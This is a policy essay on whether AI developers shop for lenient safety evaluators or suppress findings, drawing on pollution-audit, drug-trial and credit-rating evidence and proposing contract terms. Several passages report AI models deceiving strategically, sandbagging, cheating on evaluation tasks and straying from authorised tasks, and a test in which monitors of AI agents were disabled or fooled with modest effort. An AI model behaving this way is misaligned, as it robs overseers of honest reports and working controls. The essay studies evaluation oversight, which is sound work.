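David Robinson is the most senior writer of safety reports to have left a developer in protest. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its framework for managing severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In October 2026, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

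Robinson said that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI relied too much on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. Robinson wanted the kind of protection used in nuclear power and aviation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, explains this as layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human mistake can't lead to disaster. Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing as an example of the current approach failing.

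Neither Reuters nor Constantin reports any accusation that OpenAI hid test results, altered an outside evaluator's findings or chose evaluators for their leniency. Robinson described former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". Having overseen 12 safety reports, Robinson would have been well placed to notice suppression, so the absence of such accusations is mild evidence in OpenAI's favour. The evidence is only mild because a former employee may still be bound by confidentiality and may prefer to argue about the company's direction.

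OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside testers.

### Bad news that developers published

Developers have also published findings that made them look bad. The best-known example is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised against deploying that version, internally or externally. Anthropic included this advice in the system card, where journalists soon found it. Few readers would have suspected anything more if Anthropic had said only that outside experts found issues in an early version and that it had fixed them.

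Still, this bad news was easy to publish. Anthropic said the early version had a bug that it had since fixed, and no customer would ever use that version. Developers have also published unresolved problems with models they were about to sell, which is a harder test of candour, though those findings were less dramatic. In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system card that included Apollo's evidence of sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness. When OpenAI released o3, it reported that the model had cheated on METR's tasks.

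Anthropic also admitted in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months that the company did not notice at the time. A security blogger's summary of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also notes that Anthropic raised its ratings for two of the four dangers covered, though neither went above "low". No outsider seems to have known about the gap, so Anthropic could probably have avoided the embarrassment by keeping quiet.

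Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits to having been sceptical of these reports but now considers them valuable, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it didn't have to. This view assumes that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it". The classifier gap doesn't show whether that assumption is true, because a company can publish some of its mistakes and withhold others.

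Anthropic has also sometimes declined to use its power over an evaluator's text. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, they made small changes in wording and improved part of their method, but changed none of their conclusions. The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it was less likely than a deeper investigation to find something Anthropic wanted to hide. A review that Anthropic had vetoed would also have left no public trace.

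In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was a bigger sacrifice than any of these disclosures. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A developer that cared only about favourable results could have run a different test, or called the problem minor and released the model anyway.

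This shows that a bad result can change what OpenAI sells, at least when the result comes from OpenAI's own tests. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI publishes, because a company can hold back one dangerous model and still report selectively on the others.

### Whether any developer has dropped a critical evaluator

There is no documented case of a developer dropping an outside evaluator because of its findings, and the histories of the two best-known private evaluators suggest the opposite.

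METR reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated. That summer OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5 and answered a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. According to the *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), those answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. In 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI then chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

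Anthropic has treated METR in much the same way. In a pilot testing how Anthropic monitors its AI agents, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors "with modest effort". METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find the same attack very hard. Anthropic later gave METR wider access, even though METR had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report.

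Apollo's relationship with Anthropic is more ambiguous. Apollo Research lists 16 assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, of which 12 were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The first for Anthropic produced the harsh finding on Claude Opus 4, and the list includes no Anthropic model after February 2026. Those dates alone might suggest that Anthropic punished Apollo.

The details don't support that. Anthropic used Apollo again four months after the harsh finding, and Apollo produced another unflattering one. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Apollo had seen so many signs of evaluation awareness that it didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. The obstacle seems to have been a lack of time and suitable methods. The reason no later Anthropic models appear on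 the list is unknown, so their absence is at most weakly suggestive.

METR and Apollo would also be the hardest evaluators for a developer to drop quietly, because journalists and researchers would notice if either disappeared from a system card after a bad finding. A developer could much more easily drop a small firm that had tested one model under a confidential contract.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 frontier system cards and finds that the developers ran 68 percent of them. Few outside evaluators are visible, and the same ones recur across developers. Developers might hire the same evaluators repeatedly because they value good work and have few qualified evaluators to choose from, or because they have already dropped the strict ones. The map can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes only evaluators that somebody has disclosed.

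### Why the absence of a case is weak evidence

The lack of a known case is stronger evidence that none has happened if such a case would be likely to become public. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some developer has dropped an evaluator because of its findings. If such a case had an 80 percent chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower the reader's estimate to 17 percent. If it had a 10 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to 47 percent.

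An evaluator that was dropped or passed over because of its findings probably wouldn't say so publicly. OpenAI's contract excerpts treat the agreement's terms as confidential, so an evaluator might not be free to explain how the work ended. It may not know the reason either, because a developer that is unhappy with a finding can stop working with it without saying why. An evaluator that complained in public would also look indiscreet to other developers. One that was never invited would have only a suspicion to report.

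Employees and testers complained to the press about rushed tests at OpenAI in 2025, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 described a dispute about contact with METR. None of them is reported to have accused OpenAI of dropping an evaluator for its findings, though some would probably have known if it had dropped a major one for that reason. The lack of such an accusation is moderate evidence that OpenAI did not do this to METR or Apollo. It is very weak evidence about smaller firms and other developers, which have had fewer public disputes.

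A developer may be able to get the same benefit without dropping a strict evaluator. It can give the evaluator less time, fewer runs or a narrower question, all of which are easier to justify than ending a contract. Evaluators who expect to lose access over a harsh finding may also soften their reports in advance, leaving the developer nothing to punish.

### What happens after a finding becomes public

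A developer has more reason to suppress a finding if publication would force it to act. The Belfer Center study suggests that publication seldom has that effect. Companies had documented a specific response to few of the most serious findings. The researchers examined 1,120 published findings and classed 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, or about 19 percent, and only one of these cases led to binding action.

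The study can't measure suppression, because it counts only published findings. Many of these came from academics and government institutes, and anyone can test a released model without the developer's permission. The 211 adverse findings therefore show that bad news about frontier models is easy to find, but not that developers let the evaluators they hired publish it.

The study casts doubt on an optimistic reading of Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures. If a developer can publish a bad finding, make no documented change and face no penalty, it loses little by being candid. It might behave differently once a bad finding could delay a launch or lead to a fine, so its record so far is a poor guide to how open it would be then.

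### The data that would settle it

Brundage and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Developers already have most of the missing data on evaluator shopping and selective reporting in their own files.

The most basic item is a complete list of outside tests, with each test's evaluator, model version, and dates, and whether the findings became public. Readers could then see whether a system card described all three tests or only three of eight. The list should include tests that ended early and tests of models the developer never released.

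To detect shopping, researchers would also need to know what each evaluator found and whether the developer hired it again. To avoid bias, someone who doesn't know which evaluators were rehired should grade the findings. Researchers could then compare how often developers rehired evaluators after favourable and unfavourable findings. They would have to allow for skill, because a good evaluator finds more problems and may be rehired for that reason.

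Testing whether developers are more likely to rehire evaluators after favourable findings would take a lot of data. Suppose they rehire evaluators 80 percent of the time after a favourable finding and 60 percent after an unfavourable one. Researchers would need about 82 rehiring decisions after each kind of finding to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Apollo's list contains 16 assessments over two years. No single evaluator or developer could supply enough cases, so researchers would have to combine records from the whole industry, probably over several years.

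Statistics can show that developers favour lenient evaluators, but not why a developer made a particular choice. To learn why, researchers would need the list of candidates and the reasons managers wrote down when they chose, rejected or replaced an evaluator. Reasons written before the test are more useful than those written after a complaint.

Selective disclosure is easier to check than shopping because the auditor doesn't have to prove a motive. An auditor with access to the private files could draw past tests at random and compare what the developer knew with what it published. If the auditor drew 60 tests and found no misleading omissions, the rule of three would put the true rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The auditor could publish the number of misleading omissions without revealing any secrets in the files. METR did a check of this kind when it compared the public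 and private versions of Anthropic's August report, but the check covered only one section, which METR didn't choose at random.

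## What happened in other industries where clients hire their inspectors

Researchers studying factories, drug trials and bonds have had the kind of records that outsiders lack for AI. In one case, a government let the researchers change the rules for half the companies and compare the results.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit. At first each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the state's precautions. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing a false report.

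These precautions failed. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories that disclosed the price paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

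The researchers and the Board then ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the old system. The other half got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within two weeks or so.
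- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system, without having told the auditors that they might. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories were within the legal limit, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The re-checks found 59 percent over the limit and only 19 percent in that band. The auditors had apparently invented readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look odd. They even made some very clean factories look dirtier than they were, perhaps because inventing a reading just below the limit cost less than taking a real measurement.

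Under the old system, about 29 percent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. Under the new system, the figure was roughly 80 percent lower, at about 5 percent. Some false reporting continued, since new-system auditors put 39 percent of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more violations at factories the researchers had assigned to it than at factories that had hired it, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

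### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, but the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the experimenters belong to, reports a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants", which suggests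 more certainty about air than the experiment supports.

The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The Board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power more than 70 percent of the time. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Honest audits changed what factories did mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a penalty. AI developers face few penalties for bad findings, so more honest evaluations might not change their behaviour much.

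The reform also made no clear difference to how many factories avoided the audit. Roughly three in ten filed no report each year, although the law allowed the state to close them for it. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that, under the old system, the factories that didn't file included especially dirty ones.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

Each factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. An auditor who got higher pay but no re-checks could take the money and keep inventing numbers. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, they would still gain from a reputation for leniency, because factories would hire the lenient ones. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring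 still couldn't afford to do the work properly.

Auditors' bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year. Reported pollution at factories under the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonuses began, while reports from the other factories stayed flat. This timing suggests the bonuses made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time.

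The evidence that the re-checks improved reporting is weaker. When the colleges began re-measuring old-system factories, auditors with a recently re-checked client started reporting more accurately at other old-system factories too.

The package cost about $1,300 per factory. The researchers tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at $7,300 per factory, but that figure rests on strong assumptions. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors they were checking.

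### What governments copied

Gujarat adopted two parts of the package statewide in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and re-checks. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice. Factories pay a fixed price for the audit. The experiment tested all four parts together, so the 80 percent fall in false readings it found may not carry over to this smaller package.

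In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and if an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company itself) among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment. A critique by two law students, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (Law and Other Things), objects that the rules create a public register of auditors but don't require anyone to publish what the auditors find. Without that requirement, an honest report would reach the regulator but not the people who live near the factory.

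### Antidepressant trials that disappeared

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and until recently they had wide freedom over what to publish. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees much more than doctors do. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on, state in advance how it will measure success, and report the result by that measure.

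*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with medical journals. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as a success anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
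| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 percent) appeared successful. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51 percent) were successful. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the full set of trials. They still beat a placebo on average in the FDA's files, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit.

The 11 trials in the fourth column show that publishing a report isn't enough if its writers can choose which result to feature. In each trial, the drug failed on the measure the company had named in advance. Nine of the published articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

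Companies can also hide a bad trial by combining it with others. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA and found that 23 had appeared only in articles covering several trials. For most of those 23, readers could not find the trial's own result on its original question. An AI developer could hide a bad test result in the same way by reporting only the average score for five tests.

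Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Patients and doctors got the same false picture either way. Similarly, an AI evaluator might leave out a dull or embarrassing finding without any pressure from the developer.

### What changed when researchers had to register

The usual remedy is a public registry, where researchers describe a trial and its main measure of success before they know the result. The United States opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent)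 published from 2000 onwards.

The researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Registration is therefore a plausible cause of the drop, but these figures don't isolate its effect from other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore didn't claim that registration caused the drop.

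The paper did rule out some other explanations for the drop in positive results. The later trials compared a drug with a placebo about as often as the earlier ones. Industry involvement can't easily explain the drop either, since companies had contributed money or medicine to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would be expected to produce more positive results.

The best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to pick their main measure after seeing the results, almost half of the trials might have looked like successes, not far from the 57 percent before 2000.

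Later evidence suggests that journals came to report drug trials more openly, but still far from completely. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the antidepressant study in a paper also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, which examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 47 percent of the negative trials, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit about half as much as they had the older drugs'.

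Several pressures may have contributed. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73 percent within five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post results. Lawsuits and bad publicity had also made antidepressant makers more careful.

Compliance was still patchy. Five of the six newer trials that never appeared in a journal tested one drug, vilazodone, and the two newest drugs had no unpublished trials. By 2022, companies could have owed the US government more than $5 billion in fines for failing to report results, which it had not collected. Some journals that officially required registration kept publishing unregistered trials.

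### Credit ratings and company audits

Bond issuers and listed companies choose and pay the firms that rate or audit them, much as Gujarat's factories did. Nobody has randomly assigned raters or auditors in these industries, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing records.

The clearest evidence on the effect of who pays comes from the 1970s, when Moody's began charging bond issuers while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds where S&P had more to gain from being generous. Moody's serves as a rough control group, so this is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

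Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. They found that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency. The team that monitored complex debt securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

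Evidence of shopping itself is less direct, because the ratings that issuers reject are usually not made public. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that complex securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This is consistent with some issuers keeping only the most generous rating, but those securities may also have been riskier for reasons unrelated to shopping.

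Accountants call it opinion shopping when a company changes auditor to avoid an unfavourable report. Early studies found little sign that it worked, since companies that switched often got another bad report. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, argued that the right test is whether those companies would have done even worse by staying, because a struggling company may get a bad report from any auditor. He estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to switch. His result depends on a statistical model to predict reports that auditors never wrote, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive.

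In the United States, a listed company that changes auditor must file a public notice within four business days, stating whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed and whether the two had disagreed over the accounts. The old auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the notice. The company must also disclose certain earlier discussions with the new auditor, including any about what audit opinion that auditor might give. The rule doesn't stop a company from switching, but it lets investors hear from both sides. An auditor that wants other clients may still prefer not to air a disagreement.

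After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created an independent body to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also backed a proposal to make companies rotate auditors, but Congress rejected it. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation would not have been enough, because false reports were widespread there despite a three-year limit on keeping the same auditor. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to be paid up front, which is close to the remedy that Bolton and colleagues proposed.

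In May 2010, the US Senate voted to stop issuers of complex securities from choosing the agency that gave each new security its first rating. A board would assign the agency instead. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan. Critics worried that assigned agencies would have less reason to improve, and that investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed who auditors answered to.

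### How far the remedies fit AI

In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect a similar reading. AI evaluators have no agreed measure like this for the most serious risks. If a second evaluator gets a model to break into a network and the first could not, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for copying the re-checker's methods.

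Some parts of an AI test are easier to re-check than a pollution measurement, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the evaluator tested, while smoke disperses. A second team could rerun a sample of the tasks on that copy and grade the original transcripts without knowing the first team's verdicts. This would catch invented results and generous grading, but not a test that was too weak from the start.

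Random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. In the experiment's first year, 18 audit firms worked under the new system, all certified for the same job. For a test involving biological weapons, there might be only two or three suitable evaluators, so the developer would have a good idea of which one it would get even if the choice were random.

Registration would be easier to copy, but the drug studies relied heavily on the FDA's files. Researchers could count the missing trials only because the FDA, a body outside the companies, had a complete list.

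| Remedy | Strength of the evidence elsewhere | What differs for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and re-checks together | Strong for honest reporting, but from one experiment over two years | Few qualified evaluators, and penalties for bad findings are rare |
| Re-checks alone | Suggestive | No agreed measure of the truth, though a saved model can be tested again |
| Pay for accuracy | Suggestive, from timing alone | Could reward agreement with the re-checker instead of skill |
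| Payment by someone other than the client | Moderate, from bond ratings | An evaluator may still depend on the developer for access |
| Registering tests in advance | Moderate: reporting improved, but other things changed too | Models change quickly and evaluators adapt their tests, so the registry must allow dated changes |
| Fines for missing results | Weak, because the US government left them uncollected | Someone must first know that a test took place |
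| Rotating inspectors | Weak: Gujarat's limit didn't prevent false reports | Few replacements, and each needs time to learn the developer's systems |
| Public notice of a change of inspector | Little direct evidence that it deters shopping | Developers often hire for a single test, so it is unclear what counts as a change |

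## Writing a contract that limits shopping and suppression

Gujarat's reform had government backing, but an evaluator's only leverage is to refuse to sign the contract until the developer accepts better terms. The best time to ask for those terms is before any testing, when a developer that expects good results gives up little by promising to publish bad ones.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

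Evaluators have already written two sets of terms that a contract can build on. The first, AEF-1, is the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, which combines operating conditions with a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). SecureBio, another member that helped develop AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard to its biological tests. The second set, the Forum's open letter of September 2026, covers embedded evaluators and is more demanding than AEF-1.

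| Subject | AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it | The September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Versions close to release; a request for versions without filters or safety training; a public statement if access fell short | The same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who assess the same risks; private conversations with staff |
| Money and control | No payment that depends on results; no control by the developer; disclosure of funding and other conflicts | No payment that depends on results; no ownership by a frontier developer; no other significant business with one |
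| Editorial control | The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text | Full editorial control; several evaluators, free to publish their disagreements |
| Openness | Tests, software, settings, results and length of access | Methods, findings, access and contract terms; narrow confidentiality agreements |
| Redaction | Only for hazardous information or intellectual property, never to hide a bad result; a statement of the effect | A time-limited process; only for intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety |
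| Protection | No counterpart | Direct contact with the board; protection from retaliatory lawsuits; funding that survives an unflattering finding |

The AI Evaluator Forum published the letter on the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. Accenture helps sell Anthropic's models, so it appears to fail the letter's condition about other business. The letter's signatories acknowledge that it isn't comprehensive. It has no minimum testing period, publication date or neutral person to settle disputes, but a contract can add these.

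### Notice and payment

The contract should first require a public notice, posted before the evaluator uses the model. The notice would name the evaluator, the danger, the claim under test and the planned publication date. A developer could then no longer commission five tests and mention only four without readers asking about the fifth.

Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk, as Cotra points out, so someone has to draft a claim that a test could disprove. An example is "the model uses passwords without permission in fewer than 1 percent of tasks", whereas no test could disprove "the model is safe". The evaluator should also file a dated plan. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, allows evaluators to depart from the plan if they record and justify the change. They can then adapt if the model surprises them, but readers will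 notice if they swap one measure of success for another.

Rivals could learn from a notice that a new model is coming, so the developer can use a code name, and the detailed plan can stay sealed until the report appears. A developer might evade the clause by running informal "pilots" with several evaluators and signing only with those whose early results it likes. An evaluator can prevent this by refusing to do any work on an unreleased model, even work called a pilot, until the notice is public.

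The next clause fixes the fee regardless of what the evaluator finds. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for a market rate but refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* sets similar terms for assessing medical AI, and adds that assessors lock the scoring criteria before they see any output, so the client can't argue about what counts as a failure once it knows the score.

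A fixed fee puts the developer at risk of paying for sloppy work. But if payment depends on a finished report, the developer can withhold it by calling an unwelcome report unfinished. A third party could hold the money from the start and release it on the publication date, unless a neutral person finds that the evaluator didn't do the agreed work.

The developer can still reward a lenient evaluator with free computing, joint sales or another contract. The evaluation contract can require both sides to publish a list of anything else of value they give each other. An evaluator can also limit how much it depends on any client. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that does some paid consulting, caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10 percent of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*.

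### Access and time

The access clause should list everything the evaluator will get, including how many trials it can run. It should also require a public log of requests for further access, showing when each request was made, when it was answered, when the access worked and the reason for any refusal. This prevents a developer from privately refusing a crucial request and then advertising the clean result. The log takes little work to keep and reveals few secrets, though the access itself may be expensive.

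A developer could evade the log by refusing over the phone or by never answering. Requests should therefore be in writing, and two working days without an answer should count as a refusal. Slow approval is harder to prevent, but the dates in the log would at least show it.

The contract should also set a minimum testing period and require some retesting if the model changes. Otherwise, a developer could give the evaluator four weeks with one version and sell another. The evaluator should rerun the tests that the change could affect and a small sample of the others. Restarting the full period would discourage late repairs, because a developer that fixed a flaw in the last week would have to wait another month to launch, while one that ignored the flaw would launch on time.

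The parties will disagree about which changes matter, so the contract can count any further training, and any change to safeguards or standing instructions, unless the evaluator agrees to an exception. Few developers would let an outsider block a launch, so the contract could allow an early launch but forbid both sides from calling the test complete. The developer should also confirm in writing which version it released.

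### Publication and redaction

If a contract requires the developer's written approval for publication, the developer can suppress a report by doing nothing. A fixed publication date prevents this, because the evaluator may publish unless the developer raises a valid objection in time. The date could be launch day or 60 days after the notice, whichever comes first. Without the 60-day limit, the evaluator could never publish its report on a model that the developer found too alarming to launch.

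The main risk is that the evaluator reveals a flaw before the developer has fixed it. The contract could allow one delay of up to 30 days for details that would help an attacker, while the evaluator still reports on time that the flaw exists and how serious it is. Under a similar policy, FAR.AI may withhold a vulnerability until someone has fixed it, but not to protect a company from competitive harm. The contract should also end the developer's comment period several days before publication, so that the developer can't overwhelm the evaluator with last-minute objections.

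The letter's list of five grounds for redaction is reasonable. The report should mark each redaction with its ground and approximate length, and the evaluator should explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR already did part of this in its May report on four developers, where it stated at the start that it had noted all important redactions.

Marking a cut where it occurs can give information away, since a rival can learn something even from a blacked-out line under "computing power". The evaluator can list such cuts at the end of the report instead. A bigger weakness is that the developer could call nearly everything an evaluator sees "intellectual property". The contract should therefore require the developer to offer a substitute for each cut, such as a range or a paraphrase, and to get a neutral person's consent before removing the main result or the number of trials.

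### Disputes, the board and early endings

The two sides should choose that neutral person, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, before testing starts. If they wait until a dispute arises, the developer can delay the report by rejecting every candidate. The contract should set a deadline of about two days for each ruling and a fee that is the same whoever wins. The developer has to let another person see its secrets, but can vet that person in advance. The developer might still propose someone who depends on the industry for work, so the neutral person should disclose the same conflicts as the evaluator. A committee of the developer's own directors, the last resort in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, is a useful check on managers but isn't neutral.

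The evaluator should also send an unredacted report straight to the board or a regulator, so that managers can't filter out bad news. Lawyers may resist, because the report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Managers could also bury the report among other board papers. The evaluator therefore needs the right to speak to the directors without managers present, though a passive board may still do nothing.

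If either side ends the work early, the contract should let both say so publicly and explain why, subject to the same redaction grounds as the report. This clause resembles the American rule on changes of auditor and makes it harder to drop an evaluator without public notice. A developer that dismisses a careless evaluator will have to defend itself in public, which is unpleasant but not unfair if both explanations appear together. The clause must also cover expired contracts and reductions in testing, or the developer will let the agreement expire instead of ending it early.

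The last clause forbids retaliation. The developer promises not to sue the evaluator over a reasonable method or an unflattering conclusion, and not to punish employees for answering questions within written rules. Employees should be able to enforce the second promise themselves, since the evaluator may never hear that a manager blocked someone's promotion in retaliation. Even then, the manager's motive is hard to prove.

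Retaliation can also continue after the contract ends. A dismissed evaluator can test the released model through an ordinary account, unless the developer closes the account. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbour", a promise by developers not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Their terms of service prohibited much safety research, and AI companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws.

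The contract should include a safe harbour that continues after the contract ends and requires the developer to quickly restore any account that an automatic filter blocks. Because the contract names the evaluator, the developer doesn't need to worry about criminals posing as researchers. Extending the safe harbour to all good-faith researchers would be harder to administer, but it would do more to limit shopping because the developer can't choose who tests without an invitation.

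### Conflicts that the AEF-1 checklist misses

These clauses mostly restrain the developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard is too easy on the evaluator and full of loopholes, even though it is about 19 pages long. The conflict policy of a leading committee of medical journal editors is about one page.

In an invented case that illustrates the complaint, a brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

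AEF-1 has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose relevant conflicts, and an honest evaluator would apply it to this case. But specific questions are harder to overlook or interpret generously, and a contract can add some that AEF-1 leaves out.

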